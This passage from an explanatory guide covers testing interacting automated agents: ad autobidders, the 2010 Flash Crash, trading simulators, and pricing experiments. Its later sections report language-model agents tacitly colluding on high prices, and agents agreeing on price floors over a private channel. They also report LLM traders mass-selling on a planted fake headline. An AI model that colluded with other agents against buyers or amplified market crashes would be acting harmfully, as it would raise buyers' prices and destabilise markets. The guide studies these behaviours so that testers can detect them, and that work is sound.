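The market in this result is highly artificial. The autobidders have return targets but no budgets, they know every value exactly, and the same slots are always on sale. Anagnostides and colleagues also chose the values and minimum prices to reproduce the circuit. The result therefore proves what can happen but doesn't show how often it does.

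Their second result needs only the two bidders and two slots described above, but it depends on large steps. Both bidders start with the same multiplier m, and in each round they multiply it by a factor instead of adding to it:

new m = m × e^(η(2 − m))

When η is below 1, a multiplier that starts near 2 settles there. When η is about 1.1, the multiplier alternates between 1 and 3, because 1 × e^1.1 ≈ 3 and 3 × e^−1.1 ≈ 1. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that the rule is chaotic when η is at least about 1.61. A smaller step removes the problem in this case. Preventing the multipliers from falling below 1 also removed the chaos, but the bids still alternated between two levels.

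When the bids were chaotic, the platform's average revenue and the average value of the slots to the winners both still approached 4, as they did when the bids settled, so these averages did not reveal the chaos. In another example, chaos pushed both averages far below their stable level. That example has only one autobidder, which bids against fixed minimum prices, so testing it alone would reveal the problem.

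### When bids settle, or do well without settling

Simulated autobidders often behave well. *Beyond Advertising* (2025) reports stable adjustments in a simulation of sellers with budgets, using a step size of 0.01. That is much smaller than the steps in the chaotic example, but the numbers aren't directly comparable because the two rules measure money on different scales.

Afiouni and Kroer (2026), in *Convergence of Pacing Dynamics in Second-Price Auction Markets*, work out when autobidders with budgets will settle on stable bids. A rival's higher bid raises the price of the slots an advertiser still wins and takes other slots away, and these effects on the advertiser's spending partly cancel out if the competition is close. But if the advertiser wins every slot by a wide margin, it pays more, and small changes to its own bid multiplier don't change its spending.

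Afiouni and Kroer prove that the bids converge to a single outcome if each advertiser's spending always responds more strongly to its own multiplier than to all its rivals' multipliers combined. Disturbances then shrink, as they do in a feedback loop with a gain below 1. In one version of their model, the condition holds if no advertiser can ever win more than about 86% of any type of slot.

They suggest that this may explain why budget control works well in practice, and that the risk is greatest where one advertiser consistently beats much weaker rivals. A developer can look for such advertisers in auction logs and simulate their part of the market first.

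Gaitonde, Li and colleagues (2022) prove in *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* that a natural form of budget control achieves at least half of the best possible expected value, whether or not the bids converge. This measure counts an advertiser's value only up to its budget. Aggarwal and colleagues report a similar guarantee for autobidders that also have return targets.

These guarantees apply to total value, so an individual advertiser may still do badly. When one of the two bidders above takes both slots, the total value is 3 out of a possible 4, which is more than half, but the other bidder gets nothing.

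### Exploring the starting points

These examples suggest a procedure for simulating any group of agents that adjust to one another:

1. Start from many different points, most of them with unequal settings for the agents. The number of random starts needed follows the same formula as the number of episodes.
2. Run each simulation for a long time, and look at the early and late parts separately. The early part may contain temporary swings, while the late part shows whether the system has settled.
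3. Plot every agent's setting over time, as well as the averages.
4. Repeat some runs with a tiny change to one agent's starting point and the same random numbers.
5. Repeat any unstable run with a smaller step size, for longer if necessary, and with different delays between an agent's updates.

For the fourth step, Anagnostides and colleagues added a second run whose starting point was shifted by one part in a hundred million. After every half unit of time, they measured the gap between the two runs, then moved the second back to its original distance from the first. Without this correction, the runs would soon have been too far apart to show how fast small gaps grow. They repeated the process for 2,000 units of time and ignored the first 200.

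| Pattern in the plots | Likely meaning | What to run next |
|---|---|---|
| Every start leads to the same steady settings | One stable outcome among the starts tried | Other numbers of agents and other markets |
| Different starts lead to different steady settings | Several stable outcomes | More starts, to find out how often each agent loses |
| Settings repeat in a cycle | Overshooting, from large steps or from the structure of the market | Smaller steps, which stop the cycle only if they were the cause |
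| Settings never repeat, and nearby starts separate | Probably chaos | Many runs, to measure the range of outcomes |

If the system is chaotic, even rounding errors will eventually change the path of a run, so a developer shouldn't treat any single long run as a forecast. It makes more sense to set a limit on how often something bad happens, such as an advertiser missing its target by more than 20% in a week, and check over many runs whether the system stays within it.

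Averages over long periods are particularly misleading for autobidders. Every surplus or shortfall changes the multiplier, so if the multiplier stays within limits, surpluses and shortfalls must nearly cancel out over time. Paes Leme and colleagues show that an autobidder will therefore come close to its return target on average even if its bids never stop fluctuating. An advertiser who sees only a yearly figure could miss months of overspending.

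Once the simple version works, the developer can replace the invented values with values from real auction logs. But the rivals' bids shouldn't come from the logs, because recorded bids don't change in response to other bids.

### Who pays for the instability

Only the evidence on Overture's cycles comes from bids in live auctions. Both papers on the complex behavior of autobidders rely on proofs and simulations, so a developer can learn from them which failures to look for but not how common those failures are in real markets.

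Overture's cycles probably harmed several groups. The company may have lost revenue on its most popular keywords. Advertisers spent money on bidding software and consultants, and those that valued the top slot most had it only part of the time. Edelman and Ostrovsky add that users may have seen less relevant ads, if the advertisers willing to pay most for a click also tend to have the most relevant sites.

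In the autobidder models, the harm can fall on a single advertiser that happened to start with a lower multiplier. The platform can also miss it. In the chaotic example with two bidders, average revenue stayed the same while the prices advertisers paid jumped from round to round. A platform that tests its own autobidders should therefore record each advertiser's results as well as its own total revenue.

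## Testing trading algorithms against a reacting market

Interactions between automated agents are better documented in financial markets than in ad auctions, because regulators can obtain records of individual trades. The best-studied failure is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell 5–6% within minutes, with no news that could explain the fall, and recovered almost as fast.

### The Flash Crash, minute by minute

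The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies and trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Staff at two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the crash in a joint report. MarketWatch published the report's summary in *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

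Traders were already nervous that day about European government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the value of standing orders to buy the E-mini had dropped from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its stock holdings against a fall. Its program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and finished in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that also factored in price and time, and had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

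High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very often and hold positions only briefly, probably bought the first contracts. They accumulated about 3,300, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. During that time they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, and the price fell by about 3%. Soon they were mostly trading contracts with one another. In the 15 seconds up to 2:45:27, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, while the price fell by another 1.7%.

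At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange, described a fall of 12.75 index points in about half a second just before the pause. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place until an auction had set a new starting price. Prices then stabilized, and by 3:08 the E-mini was back near its level before the drop. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising, so its large sales were not enough to push prices down once buyers had returned.

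Individual stocks went through a second crisis from about 2:45. Many firms' programs stop automatically after a sharp price move so that staff can check what is going on. This is a sensible precaution for each firm, but so many programs stopped or cut back at once that some stocks had almost no buyers left. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 values, some as low as a penny. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

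### How volume sped up the sale

The fund's program treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more contracts. But fast traders also raised the volume by passing contracts among themselves, even though few of them wanted to keep any. The program then sold faster, which gave the fast traders more contracts to pass on.

The strength of this loop depends on how much trading each sale sets off. Suppose other business accounts for B contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells leads to m contracts of trading, including the sale itself:

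new volume = B + m × 0.09 × volume one minute earlier.

The loop gain is 0.09m, so if m is 5, the gain is 0.45. If B is 10,000, the program starts by selling 900 contracts a minute and levels off at about 1,640. Volume grows without limit only if each contract changes hands more than about 11 times (m > 1/0.09).

Trading records aren't enough to calculate m, because they don't show which trades would have happened without the sale. But even a gain below 1 could have done a lot of damage, because the sale was speeding up while the standing buy orders shrank. By 2:45:28, those orders were worth less than 1% of their early-morning level.

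### The dispute over causes

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, rejected the idea that the sale was to blame. It said the fund accounted for less than 9% of volume while it was selling, and less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline. The fund also sold more than half its contracts while prices were rising. This matches the regulators' figures, which put the program's sales by 2:45 at only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts.

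These figures don't rule out the loop. A program that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume will have a smaller share of the current minute's if volume is rising, and only 4.5% if volume doubles. CME Group (2015) went further, stating that it and the regulators had concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash. That is hard to reconcile with the joint report, which traces the trouble to a sale of futures.

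In *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined each account's E-mini trades from 3 to 6 May. They compared changes in traders' holdings with changes in the price, second by second. As prices fell, this relationship changed significantly for slower market makers but not for high-frequency traders. Together the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts net, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

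If the fast traders were behaving as usual, a tester looking for unusual behavior in their programs would have found nothing wrong. Their habit of quickly reselling what they bought became harmful when a seller was basing how much it sold on trading volume and there were few other buyers.

Another explanation is that the links between markets failed. Traders normally keep a stock's price similar across markets by buying it where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. Menkveld and Yueshen offer what they call suggestive evidence that this trading broke down, leaving the seller with only the buyers in one market, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*. They wrote for INSEAD Knowledge that the stocks where it broke down first were also the first to crash.

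CFTC (2015) announced charges against another suspect in the crash, Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London. It accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them to mislead others. According to the complaint, his program ran for over two hours just before the crash, kept four to six very large sell orders visible a few price levels away from where they might be filled, and put nearly $200 million of selling pressure on the price. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention (Los Angeles Times, *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020).

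Sarao's plea establishes that he spoofed, but not that he caused the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, consider it highly unlikely that he did. They analyzed the full order data to the millisecond and found that orders as far from the current price as his had little or no relation to later price changes. In their view, the fund's sale and the unsettled market were enough to cause the crash. This matters for testers because the crash counts as an interaction failure only if it didn't depend on a malicious participant.

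Aldrich and colleagues also question whether the five-second pause caused the recovery. Reports of trades in a large index fund had been reaching the market later and later. Shortly after the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds and the reports began to be labeled as late, and prices recovered at once. Traders may have come back because they could trust the data again. The pause may have been necessary for that, but its timing alone doesn't prove that it caused the recovery.

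### Knight Capital's faulty release

On 1 August 2012 the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after about 45 minutes of unintended trading. Prices moved by more than 10% in 37 stocks where Knight did over half the trading. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the problem to Knight's own software, so this was not an interaction failure.

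Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the market. A technician missed one, which still contained a function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so some orders activated the old function there.

Power Peg filled a large order by sending out many small ones. It was supposed to stop when the large order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that tracked how much of the order had been filled and had not retested Power Peg. The server therefore kept sending small orders, and the 212 customer orders that reached it led to 4 million trades, or about 19,000 each.

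Knight could have caught this without involving any other firm's algorithm, by sending one order through each server and comparing the shares requested with the shares traded. It had no such check in live trading either, and no automatic stop tied to its total exposure. Before the market opened, its system sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not act on them.

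### Why replaying past prices misses the loop

The most common way to test a trading algorithm is market replay, or backtesting, in which the algorithm trades against recorded data. This works well for a fault like Knight's. But *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) points out that the recorded market hardly responds to the algorithm under test. An algorithm trained on a replay may even learn to exploit price patterns that would disappear if other traders could react.

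In the Flash Crash loop, a contract sold during a replay adds at most one contract to the volume, because recorded traders can't resell it. So m is 1 and the loop gain is only 0.09. The fund's program would speed up by about 10% and then settle, so it would look safe. Replaying data from 6 May 2010 wouldn't help, because the recorded surge in volume would occur whatever the tested program did.

Balch and colleagues compared a replay of about an hour of recorded trading with a simulation whose traders react. They inserted large orders into the replay, typically for twice the number of shares on offer at the best price. The price jumped and then drifted back towards its recorded path.

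Their simulation had 100 simple traders. They ran 100 pairs of simulations, each with one run that included the large order and one that didn't. Each trader got the same random numbers in both runs, so any difference between them came from the order and the reactions to it. This time the price settled at a new level. The order had changed the traders' holdings and the available prices, which affected their later decisions.

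It isn't certain which result is more realistic, because nobody can rerun a real trading day with one order removed and compare the outcomes. Research on real markets generally finds that the shock from an order gradually fades, although some models include a permanent effect.

### Building a market that reacts

Balch and colleagues used ABIDES, an open-source simulator that Byrd, Hybinette and Balch (2019), in *ABIDES*, designed for studying trading agents. At its center is an order book, the exchange's list of unfilled offers to buy and sell. Suppose the best offers to buy a share are these:

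| Price | Shares wanted |
|---|---|
| $585.33 | 18 |
| $585.32 | 18 |
| $585.10 | 150 |
| $585.05 | 5 |
| $585.01 | 300 |

An order to sell 200 shares at once uses up the first four offers to buy and 9 shares of the fifth, so the best price falls by 32 cents. A replay can reproduce this drop. In a simulation, other traders may also respond to the lower price by buying, selling or cancelling their own offers.

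ABIDES keeps a queue of events in time order. *CTMSTOU driven markets* (2022) explains that an event can wake an agent, which may send messages and set a time to wake again. The simulator then jumps to the next event, with times measured to the nanosecond. Messages take time to arrive and agents take time to compute, so a test can include realistic delays.

The simplest traders in ABIDES are "zero intelligence" agents. Each has a rough estimate of the share's true value, decides at random whether to buy or sell, and places an order at a price that would give it some profit. The true value moves randomly but keeps returning to an average, and *Explaining Agent-Based Financial Market Simulation* (2019) adds occasional large shocks to make the daily price charts look more typical. Other agents in ABIDES use the stream of orders to judge which prices traders will accept.

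The choice of traders determines which failures a simulation can reveal. Balch and colleagues cite work by Wang and Wellman, who showed that spoofing can move prices in a market of agents that learn from the order stream. Spoofing could not fool traders that ignore other people's orders. A simulation will show the loop behind the Flash Crash only if one trader sells in proportion to volume and others quickly resell what they buy.

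Developers then calibrate the simulation by adjusting the mix of traders and how often they act until the simulated prices resemble real ones. Simulated markets can reproduce some well-known patterns, such as how often extreme price changes occur and how turbulent periods cluster. But very different groups of traders might produce the same patterns. A simulation can therefore match ordinary days and still be wrong about how traders react to a large sale, which is the behavior that matters most in an interaction test.

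The Flash Crash is a useful check on market simulations. Aldrich and colleagues built one in which large sales can produce such a crash without any news. The likelihood of a crash depends on the ratio of fast traders that use up standing offers to slower traders who trade on what they think shares are worth. Aldrich and colleagues acknowledge that other models might also fit the data.

Later work added traders that learn by trial and error. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in a Realistic Limit Order Book Market Simulation* (2020) used ABIDES for such agents, and *ABIDES-Gym* (Amrouni, Moulin and colleagues, 2021) gave the simulator a standard interface for training them.

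### Markets with language-model traders

More recent simulations use language models for some or all of a trader's decisions. In *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025), a language model generates the trader's intention and fixed rules set the order's price. One randomly chosen agent acts at each step, which keeps the order book simple but prevents agents from acting on the same information at the same moment.

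*Shachi* (2025) includes a version of StockAgent, a simulated market in which 50 language-model agents trade two stocks, take out loans and post on a forum for ten simulated days. It used three random seeds, too few to say much about crashes. The survey *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025) describes a market of 24 agents, four from each of six models.

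In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena (2026) simulated hundreds of agents more cheaply by using measured probabilities in place of live models. To measure the probabilities, they gave three models 108 situations in which the model owned 300 shares, and asked each model for a decision three times per situation. The situations varied in the recent price change, the stock, whether the position had lost money, and whether there was a headline about an investigation of the company.

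When the headline appeared, DeepSeek-v4-flash and Gemini-3.5-flash sold every time and GPT-5.6-luna sold 77% of the time, nearly always the whole position. The models differed more when only the price changed. Luna never traded, DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall if its position had already lost money, and Gemini sometimes sold and sometimes bought.

The simulated market trades one stock, worth $100 a share, and runs for an hour. Each agent decides every four minutes, because TradingAgents, a published trading system, took that long in its fastest setup. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. Wang and Saxena ran each setting 50 times.

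Without agents, a fake headline lowered the price by 0.1%. With 100 DeepSeek agents, the price fell by at least 5% in 2% of runs. That share rose to 30% with 150 agents and 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, the price crashed in every run, whichever of the three models was used.

The size of the fall can be checked by hand. Four hundred agents own 120,000 shares, and the headline reaches 14 out of 15 of them. If those agents all sell within four minutes, that is about 467 shares a second, and the price has to fall by about $5.80 before value traders buy that fast. When a single program sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, the price fell by only 2.6%. With 200 agents, steady selling would lower the price by $2.90, so those crashes probably happened because sales bunched together by chance.

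The fake headline requires an attacker, but the agents could also make an ordinary crash worse. A large sale modeled on the 2010 flash crash lowered the price by 9.2% without agents and by 17.3% with 400 agents that sell when prices fall. One agent's sale moves the price by about 12 cents in a calm market, so each agent would look harmless if tested alone.

A rule that froze the agents' orders after a sudden fall removed both effects, as did hard limits on each agent's position and losses. Both safeguards worked without waiting for the model, which matters because a four-minute decision takes longer than the steepest part of the 2010 crash. But none of the papers on the 15 published trading designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed described a halt that works without the model. None of the seven designs with published code enforced a loss or position limit outside the model.

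The number of agents needed for a crash applies only to this market, which resembles a thinly traded stock. The probabilities were measured from isolated snapshots, so the simulation can't show how an agent's behavior might change after an hour of losses. The simulation's value traders keep buying however far the price falls, but many buyers withdrew in 2010. A freeze that looks safe in the simulation could therefore do harm in a real market if it also stopped agents that would have bought.

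Wang and Saxena also found that language models can recognize historical events replayed to them. They showed the models a false 2013 report of an attack on the White House, sent from a hacked Associated Press account. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, often because it recognized the hoax. When the researchers replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President", Gemini sold in 96%. A replay of a famous event may test the model's memory more than its judgment, so testers should use new events or at least change the names.

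### What regulators require

In the EU, a technical standard called RTS 6 covers firms that trade with algorithms, and RTS 7 covers the markets they trade on. The main requirements do different jobs:

| Requirement | What it checks or does | Are other firms' algorithms involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test environment | Keeps untested algorithms away from live trading | Only if someone adds them or simulates them |
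| Conformance test | Checks that an algorithm works correctly with a market's own systems | No |
| Stress test | Checks that systems can handle far more messages and trades than usual | No, a generated load is enough |
| Kill function | Cancels a firm's unfilled orders in an emergency | Only in live use |
| Trading halt | Pauses or limits trading when prices move sharply | Only in live use |

RTS 7 comes closest to a joint test. A firm has to certify that it has tested its algorithm to avoid causing disorderly trading, and the market has to provide a test environment, which can be a simulation that includes disorderly conditions or securities that exist only for testing. Two firms' algorithms could interact in that environment, but neither standard requires it.

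The US rule that Knight broke also focuses on the individual firm. Adopted by the SEC in November 2010, it requires brokers to block erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset financial limits. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year. These controls should prevent another failure like Knight's, but they would not have stopped the fund's sale in 2010, which was legitimate and ran as programmed.

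Regulators rely mainly on trading halts to contain failures between firms. On 6 May 2010, none of the market-wide halts took effect. That June, the SEC approved a five-minute pause for any S&P 500 stock whose price had changed by 10% in five minutes. Exchanges now use a system called Limit Up-Limit Down. For large stocks, it stops the price from moving more than 5% from its average over the past five minutes, and pauses trading if the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds.

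Trading halts also need to be tested in a market that reacts. When Wang and Saxena added the Limit Up-Limit Down rule to their simulation, it did not pause trading in any of 300 runs with the fake headline. This may be because the average price that sets the limit follows the market price down, and a brief plunge may end before the 15 seconds needed to trigger a pause. The rule would have passed a test that used only a sudden, lasting price drop.

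Firms have good reason not to test their algorithms together, because the code is a trade secret. Aldrich and colleagues note that even after the Flash Crash, analysts could not get the specifications of the algorithms involved. A firm testing alone can only guess how others will react. An exchange could do better by letting firms submit sealed programs to a shared simulation and telling each firm only how its own program affected the price. It could start with programs that respond to volume or falling prices, since those can form a feedback loop with other traders.

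## Testing whether pricing agents keep prices high together

During the Flash Crash, anyone watching prices could see within minutes that something was wrong. Tacit collusion is harder to notice because the agents may charge steady prices that buyers are willing to pay, unlike the prices of the Amazon fly book. A tester therefore has to work out what the agents would charge if they competed, and then find out what stops them from undercutting one another.

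### The Bertrand game

In the Bertrand game, sellers set their prices at the same time, buyers respond, and each seller sees the results before the next round. Suppose two sellers each pay $10 for a unit of stock, and each sells this many units a day:

units sold = 60 − 4 × own price + 3 × rival's price

The competitive price is the one at which neither seller can earn more by changing its price alone. With this demand, a seller's best price is (100 + 3 × rival's price) / 8. If one seller charges $30, the other's best price is $23.75. The first seller's best response to that is about $21.41, and further responses approach the competitive price of $20. At $20, each seller sells 40 units and earns $400 a day.

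The monopoly price is what a single owner of both shops would charge. If both shops charge p, each sells 60 − p units and earns (p − 10)(60 − p), which is highest when p is $35. Each then earns $625.

A seller that undercuts its rival by dropping from $35 to $30 earns $900 that day, $275 more than before, while the rival earns only $250. But if the rival then drops to $20 and the first seller has to follow, the first seller earns $225 a day less than it did when both charged $35. Two days of this cost it more than it gained. Sellers that expect such a response can therefore stay at $35 without communicating.

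Researchers often score profits on a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit. If both sellers charge $30, each earns $600, a score of 89%. At $50, each earns $400 and the score is 0%, even though buyers pay far more than a monopolist would charge. Testers should therefore report prices as well as profits.

Most of the experiments below use a market with a more realistic demand formula and a unit cost of $1. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, puts the competitive price in this market at about $1.47 with two sellers and $1.33 with four. The monopoly price is about $1.93 with two sellers and $2.05 with four.

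### Why a high price proves little

Mistakes can produce high prices without collusion. If both sellers in the example wrongly believe that a unit costs $20, they will compete as hard as they can and still settle at $28, more than halfway to the monopoly price.

Misjudging demand can do even more damage. If the two prices always move together, each seller loses only one sale instead of four when both rise by $1. A program that ignores its rival and learns from such data will calculate that $35 is its best price. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) calls a similar error "collusion by mistake".

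Programs can also keep prices high because they learn badly. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) ran standard learning programs in a market where the cheapest seller wins every sale. Two copies of one program, UCB, kept prices near the maximum even though either could have earned more by undercutting the other.

Lee saw something similar with four copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In 4 of 20 runs, the agents settled at their opening price of $3.00. Each agent earned less than half the competitive profit, yet in their notes the agents described a stable cooperative arrangement.

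Buyers overpay in all these cases, and Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that the overpayment is what matters for policy. But a developer needs to know the cause to fix it. Running an agent alone as a control can rule out some mistakes. When Keppo and colleagues let their agent run a market alone, it came within 1% of the monopoly price, so it could learn from sales figures.

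### Forcing a price cut

Many economists speak of collusion only when sellers protect high prices by punishing anyone who undercuts. A developer can test for this in four steps:

1. Let the agents run until their prices settle, and save the state.
2. Force one agent to cut its price for one round.
3. Give that agent back control of its price, and watch until prices settle again.
4. Rerun from the saved state without the cut, and compare that agent's total profit in the two runs.

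| What happens after the cut | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The others cut their prices, the forced cut loses money, and prices climb back | Tacit collusion |
| The others barely react, and the cut pays | The agents were missing a chance to earn more |
| All prices fall and stay low | Fear of a lasting price war held prices up, or they were stuck until something disturbed them |

Calvano and colleagues used a forced price cut to show that learning programs can collude without being told to. Their Q-learning programs estimated how profitable each price would be after every combination of the previous round's prices. The programs could not exchange messages. They began by choosing prices at random and gradually shifted to the ones that had earned the most. In 1,000 sessions with two sellers, the average profit score was 85%.

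The researchers then forced one program to undercut the other. When both had settled at $1.78, the other program responded in the next round by cutting its own price by about 13%, to about $1.54. In most cases the old prices returned within five to seven rounds. More than 95% of the forced cuts lost money for the program that made them.

After a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again. A system that simply drifts back to its resting point would be unlikely to do that, so the extra drop looks like punishment.

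Two controls support this reading. Prices stayed close to the competitive level both when the programs had no memory of past prices, and so couldn't punish a price cut, and when they gave no weight to future rounds, so later punishment couldn't deter a cut.

About a third of the sessions ended in a repeating cycle of prices, somewhat like the bidding cycles in Overture's auctions. In those sessions, the researchers forced a price cut from every point in the cycle and averaged the results. A tester who forced only one cut could mistake the cycle's next price change for a reaction to the cut.

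### Prompt wording and the fear of price wars

Language-model agents can reach high prices much faster. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents compete for 300 rounds. Each agent saw up to 100 rounds of past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes to guide its next decision. The researchers did not tell the agents how demand worked.

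The researchers compared two prompts, both of which made long-run profit the top priority. The first added that the agent should not do anything that undermines profitability, and the second added that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Over 21 runs each, both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price. When the researchers asked, agents given the first prompt also answered that lower prices sell more, so the extra information in the second prompt doesn't explain the difference.

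Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such plans affect prices, Fish and colleagues rewound runs to an early round, replaced an agent's plan with a warning about price wars, and erased its other notes. The agent then charged about 4 cents more on average. Replacing the plan with one to undercut lowered the price by about the same amount, so erasing the notes can't explain the increase.

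The evidence that agents actually punished price cuts is weaker, because Fish and colleagues did not force a price cut. They measured how agents reacted to ordinary price changes in the last 200 rounds. If a rival's price was 10 cents lower, the agent's next price was about 1 cent lower with the first prompt and 0.2 cents lower with the second. These small responses are a mild deterrent, so the agents may have been avoiding a price war that neither was likely to start. A larger cut might have provoked a stronger reaction.

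The effect of a prompt's wording on prices can be hard to predict. Fish and colleagues also told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should make future punishment matter less. The average price stayed at about $1.69, and the agents mentioned price wars more often. But when Keppo and colleagues told agents to give future profits no weight, prices fell to the competitive level. Developers should therefore test the exact prompt they plan to release and retest it after any edit.

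Newer models can still keep prices high. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt, and the average price was $1.79. Asking a model whether it would help sellers collude can't replace a test, since GPT-4 had said it would not.

### With and without a private channel

In its August 2026 experiment, Anthropic put three to eight agents in a Bertrand game, where sellers compete on price. It told each agent to maximise its own profit, and all of them paid the same wholesale price. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on price floors by round 3. One had already written in round 1 that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". A tester could find this open cartel by reading the messages.

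Anthropic also calls it collusion when the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through public listings, with no direct channel between them. But matching prices don't prove collusion, because identical sellers would also charge the same price under full competition. To tell the two apart, we would need to know both how far the prices were above the competitive level and how the agents responded to a price cut, and Anthropic reports neither.

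### Are these markets too simple?

Most of these experiments have only two sellers, and collusion should be harder with more. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, the profit score fell from 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four, which is still high.

Keppo and colleagues ran a similar test with agents based on a DeepSeek model. The average price was $1.80 with two sellers, $2.00 with three, $1.63 with four and $1.51 with five. Under the test's demand formula, the competitive price is $1.33 with four sellers and about $1.31 with five, so the last two averages were about 23% and 15% above it. Keppo and colleagues report only 11% and 3% because they use the two-seller competitive price of $1.47 throughout, and they conclude from these lower figures that adding sellers eventually breaks up collusion.

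Real demand also varies more than demand in these markets. When Calvano and colleagues made demand change at random, the profit score fell only to 80% or 70%, depending on the size of the changes. It fell below 60% when a second seller entered and left the market at random. They tested each complication separately, so the effect of combining them is unknown.

A stronger objection to the Q-learning results is that the programs take so long to learn. With typical settings, they needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, or eight years at one round every five minutes. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but what the program learned would depend on the partner it trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit score fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time. A short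 test with unfamiliar partners could therefore miss collusion that would soon return.

Other learning programs might not collude. In Bichler and colleagues' winner-takes-all market, 20 of the 21 pairings without UCB ended at competitive prices after ten million rounds.

Learning time is much less of an obstacle for language models. In Lee's experiments, most of the markets that settled did so within about 30 rounds.

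### Mixing different models

Sellers in a real market may also use different models. Lee tested inexpensive models from four companies in markets with four sellers, with 20 runs of 200 rounds for each mix. These are some of the results:

| Sellers | Average price | Profit score |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek Flash | $1.51 | 24% |
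| Four GPT-5 nano | $2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | $2.08 | 92% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | $1.56 | 33% |
| One of each | $1.41 | 2% |

Using different models doesn't reliably prevent high prices. The average score was 31% in mixed markets and 40% in markets with one model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The GPT agents had a negative score because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that they lost too many buyers.

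Lee also recorded how agents responded when another seller newly undercut them by at least a cent. After round 30, undercut Gemini agents lowered their own price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude agents did so 18% of the time. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents, the DeepSeek agents charged about 6 cents less on average and earned more than the Gemini agents, which mostly tolerated the lower prices.

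High prices in these markets therefore seem to depend more on inertia than on punishment. But the agents chose these undercuts themselves, and many may have been small. Forcing one agent to cut its price to $1.50 would be a tougher test. If the other three sellers stayed at the monopoly price, the cut would raise that agent's profit by about 70% and reduce each rival's by about 60%.

A language model can also push prices up when its rival follows a simple rule. In one run by Bichler and colleagues, the rival raised its price after any sale and lowered it otherwise. From round 3, the language-model agent matched the rival's price. The two then split the sales, so the rival kept raising its price and the agent kept matching it. Both reached the maximum price in round 21.

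### Evidence from German petrol stations

Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied pricing software used at German petrol stations. According to Lee's summary, margins in markets with two local firms rose after both adopted the software, but not when only one did. This resembles comparing a joint run with a solo control, and it suggests that the interaction mattered. But the firms chose when to adopt the software, so other changes may have contributed to the rise. Margins also can't show whether the programs punished price cuts.

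### Changing what the agents see

The results of these tests may depend as much on what an agent sees as on which model it uses. Keppo and colleagues found that prices were 22% above the competitive level when both agents could see each other's past prices, but only 7% above when one could not. Bichler and colleagues changed one feature of their agents at a time. Hiding the rival's prices and replacing the full history with a summary lowered prices the most, although individual runs varied widely.

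A developer whose agents keep prices high could therefore try both changes and repeat the forced price cut. They should also check the agent's profit when it competes with rivals that can still see everything, because a seller that loses money from the change will have a reason to undo it.

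## Testing for deadlock and overload on shared resources

Agents that share a limited resource usually need to act differently from one another. If they all try to use the same file, server or time slot at once, they may block one another or overload the system. Developers can test for both problems with small experiments in which agents compete for a fixed number of resources.

### Five philosophers and five forks

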